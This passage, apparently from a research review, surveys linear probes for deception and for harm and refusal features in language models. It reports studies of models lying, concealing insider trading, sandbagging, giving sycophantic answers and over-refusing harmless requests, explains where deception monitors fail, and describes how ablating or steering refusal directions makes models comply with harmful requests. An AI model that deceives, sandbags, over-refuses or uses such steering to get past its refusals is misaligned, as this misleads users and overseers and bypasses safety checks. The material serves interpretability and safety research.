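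The probes may have tracked how probable a statement was rather than whether it was true. In LLaMA-2-70B, truth and log-probability correlated at 0.85 for the plain statements and at −0.63 for the negated ones. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A probe that tracks probability therefore tends to get plain statements right and negated ones wrong.

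Another suspect was a "close association" between the two places. Suppose an activation is t·u + c·v, where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and c is +1 if the city lies in the named country and −1 if it does not. In plain statements c = t, so the difference of means is 2u + 2v. In negated ones c = −t, which gives 2u − 2v. If u and v are at right angles, the dot product of these two directions is

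4(|u|² − |v|²).

The directions are roughly opposite if v is much longer than u, at right angles if the lengths are equal, and roughly the same if u is much longer. Marks and Tegmark saw these three cases in the early, middle and later layers of LLaMA-2-13B, respectively. Training on plain and negated statements together gives 2u. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) later described a two-dimensional subspace that separates truth from polarity (whether a statement is plain or negated). Ying and colleagues say this subspace explains the earlier failures on negation.

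Marks and Tegmark also looked for activations that the model uses when it labels a statement true or false. They ran the model on "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced some activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence made the model more likely to label the Chicago statement true.

A probe that succeeds on new topics may still not track honesty. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on honest and false answers about 12 geography facts perfectly separated honest from false answers about science and history. But the answers in all three subjects followed the same templates, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the templates instead of deception.

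### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so some researchers began probing for the intention to deceive instead of truth. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, used system prompts to tell Llama-3.3-70B to be either honest or dishonest, then inserted the same true statement as its answer in both cases. They gave the probe the answer without its last five tokens, so that a beginning such as "The blue whale is the" could still continue truthfully or falsely. They tested their probes on scenarios in which the model hides insider trading, plays a deceptive character or deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging). Jayabahu gives their AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999.

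This training set contains no lies, and its labels record only which instruction the model received. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* calls such pairs "context-defined" because only the prompt differs. It contrasts them with "content-defined" pairs, which have the same prompt but different answers. Context-defined pairs cannot separate an intention to deceive from an instruction to deceive.

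Later work qualified the high scores. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a probe of this kind flagged many harmless pieces of fiction as deceptive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set Apollo's detection threshold. With a corrected threshold that flags 1% of honest responses, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive ones instead of at least 96%. The correction does not change the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

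### Fifteen personas and three confounders

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes on role-play. They wrote system prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts, including contemporary characters such as a flat-earther, fictional ones such as a Party member from *1984*, and historical ones such as a medieval physician. The prompts described the characters but did not dictate their answers. Each character received about 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film crew staged the 1969 Moon landing. Three models answered all 1,486 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The study counted an answer as honest if it agreed with the model's default belief, meaning the stance it takes as an ordinary assistant.

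Most of the probes seemed to work on these responses, but a probe could score perfectly just by recognizing the system prompt, because every false answer came with a character's prompt and every true one with the assistant's. The researchers also inserted both answers after the character's prompt, so that the system prompt no longer distinguished true answers from false ones. This "shared-persona" test also reverses some other correlations, because the true answer is now less likely than the false one and breaks the instruction to stay in character.

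Three further tests set truth against one suspected confounder at a time:

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz in which only wrong answers score points. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, the next wrong answer is always more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
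- **Compliance.** The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong one follows it, as in the example with square and round brackets.

The table lists each probe by its training data. The first two rows are versions of one probe. All scores are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Own prompt | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
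| **True and false statements, no chat format** | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| **The same statements as chat replies** | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| **Honest or untruthful instruction, unsupervised** | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| **Honest or dishonest instruction, supervised** | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| **Characters with a motive to deceive** | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
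| **Answers to "Did you lie?"** | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| **True and false replies to one prompt** | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| **Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?"** | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| **Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?"** | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Seven of the eight probes score below chance on compliance, most of them far below. The eighth scores 0.956, but it is completely inverted on persona belief and mostly inverted on answers under their own prompts, so its high score does not show that it tracks honesty.

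When the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt instead, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, so the failures under shared personas are not a general effect of inserting text that the model would not have written. The probe trained on true and false replies to one prompt was the most stable of the eight under shared personas. In its training data, as in the shared-persona test, the prompt cannot predict the label.

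The compliance results depend on the model. That probe scored 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4, and four of the eight probes scored above 0.5 on Gemma 4 in every version tested. The same training data can therefore produce a probe that tracks compliance in one model and truth in another.

### Adding answers that break the instruction

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts in three equally common formats. The first two are plain and negated statements in reply to "Please state a fact", so only true statements follow the request. In the third, the system prompt instructs the model to answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly, for instance by saying "No" when asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data includes both possible answers and labels them by their truth. A third of the training examples are therefore true answers that break the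 instruction or false answers that follow it, neither of which appeared in the older statement probes' training data.

On Llama, this probe scored 0.980 on answers under their own prompts, 0.976 under shared personas and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. The researchers changed one ingredient at a time to see where the improvement came from:

| Version of the statement probe | Shared persona | Compliance |
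|---|---|---|
| **Original, reads the statement's last token** | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| **Reads the end-of-turn token** | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| **Also uses the chat format** | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| **Also includes forced wrong answers** | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain under shared personas came from reading a different token, but the probe passed the compliance test only after the researchers added the exceptions. The last version uses the same two topics as the older ones, so the extra topic in the full probe does not explain the full probe's success.

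The perfect scores on the confounder tests are less impressive than the persona results, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those confounders. The quiz also gives the correct answer before the model replies, so a probe could pass by comparing the reply with the prompt. Under shared personas, the new probe scored 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4. Its lowest score was 0.693, on Gemma 3 with a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The probe did worst on fictional characters in all three models, possibly because pretraining text describes their worlds at length and consistently.

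A probe can score highly on all three tests and still do badly under shared personas. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance. It also scored 1.000 on answers under their own prompts, but 0.171 under shared personas. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounders probably remain to be found.

### One general probe or several narrow ones

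Balancing the training data can isolate an honesty feature only if the model has one. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a truth direction could arise. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that detects which kind of text it is reading can better predict the next words. The paper's one-layer model first memorized individual facts and only later separated true from false along a line. This explains a direction for true and false text, but it does not imply that every kind of lie uses it.

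Ying and colleagues propose that a model's truth directions range from some that work in all domains to others that work in only one. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of their five types of truth worked on the other four, but such probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. To collect those lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. The honest examples had the same question and biography, but the model kept its original answer.

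The probe trained on all the domains together worked in each of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that the narrow probes missed it.

Chat training seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other kinds of falsehood. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on four types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the scores were 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether the change in activations causes the behaviour.

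The joint probe could succeed even if the model has no single honesty feature. Suppose true and false facts differ along u, honest and sycophantic answers differ along s, and u and s are at right angles and equally long. A probe with the weights u + s then works in both domains, even though they share no feature. Ying and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their general direction failed to steer the model. Transfer to domains the probe was not trained on is better evidence of a shared feature. That evidence is strong for the five types of truth and weak for sycophancy.

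Natarajan and colleagues argue for several probes instead. They trained 2,000 probes of Apollo's type on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while no other factor explained more than 3%. They then used instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

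| | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| **Apollo's original instructions** | 0.689 |
| **Best single probe, chosen on separate examples** | 0.721 |
| **Best probe for each dataset, chosen on the test data** | 0.797 |

The largest gain was on questions from MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. The original probe scored 0.374 on them, and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX. A probe for overt lies did not flag the answer, but the original probe did, perhaps because a spokesperson is supposed to protect the company.

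Choosing the best of many probes on the test data inflates the score, so Natarajan and colleagues also chose a probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, against about 6% by chance. On artificial data for each type of deception, the matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases. The researchers recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use probes built for those.

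They also conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content, because the instructions matter much more than the facts. But the instruction is the only thing that differs within a training pair, so changing it would have a large effect even if the probe tracked only the instruction. They acknowledge that the probes partly capture a signal shared by several types of deception. The scores of six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85.

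The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Each of the 16 probes was trained on a single pair of instructions, so the small gain from 0.689 to 0.721 does not show what training on many kinds of deception would achieve. A general probe needs labelled examples from every important domain, and a set of narrow probes needs someone to anticipate the types of deception, so both can fail on a type nobody included.

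### Lies with different motives

Liars' Bench, a collection by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), tests detectors on unfamiliar types of lies. The lies differ in the model's reason for lying and in whether they concern the world, the conversation or the model itself. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors did little better than guessing in many of the collection's settings.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, followed up with probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Their training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression at 20% and 66% of the model's depth. The last column is for a probe trained on the same kind of lie at the deeper layer:

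| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Persuading the user of a falsehood about itself** | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| **Denying that it knows the user's gender** | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| **Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context** | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| **Denying knowledge of a hazardous task** | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column use activations from after a follow-up question about deception, so the training data is not the only cause of the gap. Even so, these scores show that the information is available.

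Moustafa and colleagues take the scores near 0.13 to mean that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a simple fabrication. The inversion could also occur because the probe tracks compliance. Safety training teaches models to refuse to share hazardous knowledge, so a probe that scores disobedience as dishonesty would score a false denial of that knowledge as honest. Cooney and colleagues found errors in the labels of these harmful scenarios, but random errors would move a score towards 0.5, not far below it.

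A mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set in any comparison. Ying and colleagues succeeded with joint training, but they trained their joint probe on examples from every test domain. The three types of lie in DolusChat also come from one collection, so mixing them varies the form of the lie but adds little variety in situation or motive.

The cross-dataset weakness appears in smaller models too. One experiment used Apollo's role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from their own training dataset. Across 30 tests on a different dataset, the mean was 0.468. Probes trained on role-play were inverted on sandbagging in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

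This test has two weaknesses. Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the responses, so the probes on the smaller models were not reading the activations of a model producing its own lie. The datasets also differ in format, since the role-play data is free dialogue and the sandbagging data is multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, probes on even the smallest model scored 0.99 or more, which suggests that some surface feature may reveal the label. The result shows that a high score on one dataset is weak evidence of a high score on another, but it does not contradict Apollo's scores for the 70-billion-parameter model.

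### Restricting the probe to a few directions

A probe with fewer inputs has fewer spurious features to rely on, if the remaining inputs still encode honesty. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with the same Apollo datasets. They trained on role-play and used the top 100 principal components as inputs, which are the directions along which the role-play activations vary most.

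A search then added one component at a time, keeping whichever most improved the score on the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from role-play. With 8 to 15 components, these probes did nearly as well as probes trained on the new dataset. But the search needs labelled lies from that dataset, so the result shows only that a suitable subspace exists.

To find one without those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the role-play texts that scored highest and lowest on it. The model also rated how likely the described contrast was to carry over to other situations. This is similar to SHIFT, with a model in place of the person who judges the features. They kept the 19 components with the top rating:

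| | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| **All activations** | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| **Components chosen by the language model** | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| **Components chosen with labels from the new dataset** | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model closed 78% of the gap on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. Two simpler rules for choosing components did not find the right subspace. The components that the ordinary role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations. The components that best separated honest from deceptive sandbagging answers scored below chance when the probe took its weights from role-play, so a component can be informative in two datasets but relate to deception in opposite directions.

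These results also depend heavily on technical choices. The same model and pair of datasets that gave 0.606 gave 0.157 in the test on five small models. That test used a shallower layer, which may explain part of the difference.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose the subspace before looking at any deception dataset. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three main directions in which the averages differ. A probe then received only an activation's coordinates along those three directions.

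For most pairs of datasets, this probe transferred better than one trained on the full activations, especially where the full-activation probe did badly. But it sometimes did worse on new examples from the dataset it was trained on. The experiments covered two small models, and the results were broadly similar on the 8-billion-parameter one.

If one of the three coordinates is honesty, at most two can be spurious, so Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem would require only three training environments instead of thousands. But honesty may not be one of them. The coordinates measure how much a response resembles that of a spin doctor or a whistleblower, and a role-play prompt could change that resemblance without making the response more or less true. Mahadik and Skapars did not test the probe on true and false answers given under the same persona.

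### Checking what the model believes

All of these tests assume that researchers know when a model is lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it or learned to say it automatically.

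The researchers therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning reveals the belief. In one example, the user asks for a French translation of a diary-like sentence. The model reasons that the user is female and uses feminine word forms in the translation. When the user asks directly whether the model knows their gender, it reasons that it does but should deny this, and answers that it has no such information. The researchers also checked that these models acted on the hidden belief in tasks outside their training.

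Probes and a detector based on output probabilities did well when models were prompted to lie, with median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. On the 13 trained models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, with the "Did you lie?" probe doing best. A language model that read the models' written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning. They note that this circularity is hard to avoid because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection.

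### What counts as a lie in role-play

Researchers would disagree about whether role-play can count as lying even if they knew everything a model believed. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the default assistant's belief, even when it fits the character. They argue, on safety grounds, that a false claim poses the same risk to a user who reads it, whatever led the model to make it. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite in the context where it makes the statement. Under their definition, a model that sincerely adopts a false belief because it is playing a role does not lie when it states that belief.

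Ying and colleagues use yet another rule for one of their datasets, in which a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a fourth rule, for replies from Liars' Bench. A reply is a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. Applied to the same two cases, the rules disagree:

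| A lie is a statement that... | As a flat-earther, the model says the Earth is flat | Told to pretend to be dishonest, it says something true |
|---|---|---|
| **contradicts the default belief** | Lie | Honest |
| **contradicts the belief held in that context** | Lie, unless the role changed the belief | Honest, unless the role changed the belief |
| **violates the user's expectation** | Honest | Lie |
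| **is wrong and follows an instruction to deceive** | Honest | Honest |

Better training methods cannot settle this, because they all start from labels or from a decision about what is spurious. A dataset with equal numbers of answers in four groups, based on whether they agree with the default belief and whether they agree with the character's, can train a probe for either kind of agreement. Under the first rule in the table, the character's belief is a spurious feature that the probe should ignore, but under the second it is the intended feature whenever the role has changed what the model believes. Group balancing separates the two kinds of agreement, but researchers still have to decide which one is honesty, and which one to remove if they use erasure.

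The choice can turn a failed probe into a successful one. In the shared-persona test, every answer that agrees with the default belief contradicts the character's, so the "Did you lie?" probe that scored 0.171 on Gemma 4 would score 0.829 as a detector of statements that contradict the character's beliefs. The model may answer the follow-up question in character, since a conspiracy theorist who calls the Moon landing real is contradicting their own beliefs. The probe's perfect score in the test with Nora counts against this explanation, although that prompt only describes a private belief and does not ask the model to act on it.

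The appropriate rule depends on the detector's purpose. A filter that protects patients from false medical advice should flag a model that plays a medieval physician and recommends bleeding for a fever, whatever the model believes in that role. A monitor for models that deceive their developers would raise constant false alarms if it flagged every villain in a story. Natarajan and colleagues expect AI companies to prefer probes that ignore harmless role-play.

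## Harm and refusal features: wording, topic and behaviour

A request can sound harmful, it can be harmful, and a model can refuse it. These properties usually occur together, but each can occur without the others:

| Request | Sounds harmful | Is harmful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How to build a bomb** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **How to bake bread** | No | No | No |
| **How to kill a Python process, asked of an overcautious model** | Yes | No | Yes |
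| **The same question, asked of a better model** | Yes | No | No |
| **A polite request for a poison recipe that gets past the model** | No | Yes | No |

A harm probe should track the second property, and a refusal feature should track the third. Most training sets contain only requests like those in the first two rows, where the three properties are perfectly correlated.

### Computing a refusal direction

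Arditi and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2024. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, used it as follows:

1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and record the activations at every layer for the last few tokens of the prompt.
2. Take the difference of means for each layer and token, with the harmful prompts as the positive examples. Each result is a candidate direction.
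3. Ablate each candidate in turn and keep the one that reduces refusals most, leaving out candidates that change the model's other predictions too much.

Let w, h and r be the vectors for harmful wording, harm and refusal. If the three always agree, the difference of means is 2w + 2h + 2r. The researchers dropped harmful prompts the model was not inclined to refuse, to ensure that the activations were related to refusal. This removed the examples that could have separated h from r.

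The third step favours directions that affect refusal, but it cannot distinguish between the components either. A model that represents a request as more harmful will probably refuse it more often, so adding h could cause refusals, as adding r does.

Experiments in other languages show that the direction does not depend on English vocabulary. The researchers translated the prompts into 13 languages, and ablating the English direction made the models comply with far more harmful requests in all of them. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. However, the activations of harmful and harmless prompts were often harder to tell apart outside English. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. The same direction can therefore control refusal even in a language where the model often fails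 to detect harm.

### Harmless requests in a harmful format

Harm probes are trained to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained them on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the last token's activation at the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the training datasets but much lower on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B was trained on harmful questions from ForbiddenQuestions and harmless instructions from Alpaca. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.4% when tested on AdvBench, which contains only harmful prompts, so it classified nearly all of them as harmless. The probe may have learned to tell questions from instructions, and AdvBench consists of instructions.

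These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold, so they do not measure how much of the signal is lost. If every score on the new data were 5 points lower, the probe could miss every harmful prompt and still rank them all above the harmless ones. This probe's ranking was not perfect, because it missed 99.6% of the AdvBench prompts and classified 5.4% of the harmless prompts in a collection called Dolly as harmful. If we pair each Dolly prompt with each AdvBench prompt, at least 0.054 × 0.996, or 5.4%, of the pairs are in the wrong order, and at least 0.004 × 0.946, or 0.4%, are in the right order. The AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.004 to 0.946.

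Probes can fail even when a model has a usable signal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of the English harmful prompts in the multilingual study, which took some of them from AdvBench. The two probes on that model detected only 15% and 42% of the AdvBench prompts, so they were not using whatever the model relies on to refuse.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences. These scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, mostly above 95%. A probe's high score on such data is therefore weak evidence that it detects harm. The naive Bayes results do not show that the probes also count words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

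A more direct test changed the meaning and kept the format. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for a rewrite is "harmless", so an accuracy of 20.6% means that the probe raised a false alarm on 79.4% of them. GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to remove the original format. For AdvBench, the results were:

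| | Accuracy on original data | False alarms on rewrites | False alarms on paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-4B** | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The format clearly affects the probes, because the rewrites are harmless before and after paraphrasing. Individual words seem to affect them too, since false-alarm rates were 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary from the XSTest benchmark.

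This evidence does not fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the probes learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. Suppose a probe with a threshold of 0 gives a bomb request a score of 6, the matching bread request 2 and a typical Alpaca prompt −4. If other pairs score similarly, the probe wrongly flags every harmless rewrite but still ranks each harmful prompt above its harmless counterpart. Comparing the scores within each pair would show whether the probe responds to harm as well as format. If it does, adding the rewrites to the training data as harmless examples should help, for the same reason that group-balanced data helps bird classifiers.

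### Separate directions for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, included two of the missing groups, harmless requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. They computed one cluster centre from refused harmful requests and another from answered harmless requests, then checked which centre was closer to the requests in each of the two missing groups.

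A chat prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The extra groups tended to cluster with equally harmful requests at the last token of the user's text, regardless of how the model responded, but at the last token of the whole prompt they clustered with requests that the model treated the same way.

This separates harm from refusal, but it may not separate refusal from wording. When models refuse harmless requests, it is usually because the requests sound harmful, and when they answer harmful ones, it is often because the requests sound innocent. If that was true of all the examples, the refused requests sounded harmful and the answered ones sounded innocent in all four groups. The clusters at the last token could then reflect either wording or refusal, while the clusters at the end of the user's text would reflect harm rather than wording.

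Zhao and colleagues also appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the direction extracted at the end of the user's text changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which they interpret as a sign that the model still judged the request harmless.

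In the comments on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that "No" answers the question and is not a refusal to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce the words it usually uses to refuse. If so, the direction could make "No" more likely whatever the model's judgement, and the second result would be weak evidence about that judgement. The first result is unaffected, because a direction that only promoted refusal words would not produce "Certainly".

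*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmfulness and refusal directions at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and much less similar in the late layers, and four other model families showed the same kind of structure. The labels cannot explain the difference between the directions, because both came from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and only the token position differed. Support for the names "harmfulness" and "refusal" therefore comes from tests like those of Zhao and colleagues.

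Chua and colleagues also computed directions from the model's responses. For refusal, they took the mean activation on refusals of harmful requests and subtracted the mean on harmful answers to the same requests, which holds the harm of the request constant. For harm, they compared harmful answers with answers to harmless requests, neither of which are refusals. At layer 27, each response direction was similar to the prompt direction for the same concept and nearly at right angles to the directions for the other concept. This is better evidence for two features than the prompt directions alone, because these contrasts differ in more than token position. At layer 12, however, all four directions were similar.

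The choice of layer therefore affects how well a direction separates harm from refusal. Two other studies of Llama-3.1-8B in this section took their refusal direction from layer 11, next to the layer where Chua and colleagues found the two hardest to tell apart. A direction from that depth may control refusals well and still represent a mixture of harm and refusal.

In one of those studies, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) examined the order in which the features act. They looked for features that affect refusal in each of seven categories of harm. Some features appeared in every category and seemed to relate to refusal itself, while others were specific to topics such as violence or drugs. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models tested. Suppressing random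 features reduced it by 5% in Gemma-2-2B and 19% in Llama-3.1-8B. So in these models, harm features contribute to refusal by activating refusal features.

Zhao and colleagues likewise report in a forum post that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. A harm probe trained on one topic may therefore fail on another even if its training data contains no shortcut. This also makes topics a doubtful choice of environments for IRM.

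If harm has its own direction, a monitor can use it to detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which checks whether the model's hidden state at the end of the user's text falls in the harmful or harmless cluster. On persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had complied with, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model. The harm signal also barely changed when the models were fine-tuned to accept harmful requests.

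*HARC* instead fine-tunes the model so that its harm and refusal directions become active together. This makes refusals harder to circumvent, and the paper reports no increase in over-refusal. But the fine-tuning also recreates in the model the correlation that researchers want to remove from probes, so a monitor may gain less from measuring harm and refusal separately.

### Several refusal directions, and a persona that overrides them

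The difference of means gives one refusal direction per layer and token, but others can work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent. Their loss has three parts, which reward a direction if

- ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests,
- adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and
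- ablating it leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged.

The last part penalizes side effects, which the difference of means does not do. Ablating the difference-of-means direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new direction lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the new directions reduced this side effect by 40% on average. The usual refusal direction is therefore not clean by the standard set out at the start.

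The researchers also found cones of refusal directions. If b₁, …, bₙ are the edges of a cone, every combination Σ λᵢbᵢ with no negative λᵢ controls refusal. Showing that a direction controls refusal therefore does not show that it is the single correct one.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Later layers can combine them, so ablating one may change how active the other is in those layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore call two directions independent only if intervening on either leaves the other unaffected. Even by this standard, they still found several independent refusal directions.

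Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as lacking an ability or receiving an unclear request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to those for missing abilities or information, but adding any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core set of features that all kinds of refusal share, while other features shape the style of each kind. Testing a direction by adding it may therefore not reveal that it came from the wrong kind of refusal.

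A persona can override the refusal signal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although 56% of the responses were incoherent and only 42% counted as compliance. Projecting the persona direction back out raised refusals to 96.8%, while projecting out a random direction left them at 1.6%. The persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only −0.18, so the persona direction was not simply the refusal direction reversed.

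The return to 96.8% is limited evidence because the researchers removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it, which mostly undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later restored refusals to 85.9%, which is better evidence that the persona acts in the late layers. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. A probe that reads the refusal signal before the late layers could predict a refusal when the model does not refuse.

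### Over-refusal as a learned shortcut

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, can result from the same kind of correlation in the model's own training. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, point out that a harmful request usually contains harmless parts. In "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?", both "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but fine-tuning the model to refuse the request also links these phrases to refusal. The researchers call such parts *refusal triggers*.

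To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request with as few changes as possible to remove the harm. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. The researchers kept only the rewrites that GPT-4o would answer. GPT-4o then reworded the triggers at three levels of decreasing similarity to the original.

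Safety fine-tuning minimized

α · (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests with answers).

At α = 1, the training data contain no answered requests and the model can minimize the loss by refusing everything, so it unsurprisingly refused every trigger. The results at α = 0.2 are more informative. A Llama 3 model that had previously refused almost nothing refused 71.4% of the triggers and 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% of the three reworded versions. Refusals became less common as the requests became less similar to the harmful training data.

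For each harmless test request, Xue and colleagues also compared the last token's activations from layer 15 onwards with those of the triggers, averaging the cosine similarity over the 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest triggers. Refused requests were closer to the triggers than answered ones. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that similarity to a trigger causes refusal, but the impending refusal could instead cause the similarity. The fine-tuned model refuses nearly all the triggers, and late-layer activations at the end of a prompt partly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Any two requests that it refuses may therefore have similar activations there, whatever their content. Measuring the similarity before fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

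The usual remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 such examples from Alpaca with only 248 that they had built from the triggers. The table gives averages over their five harmless and three harmful test sets:

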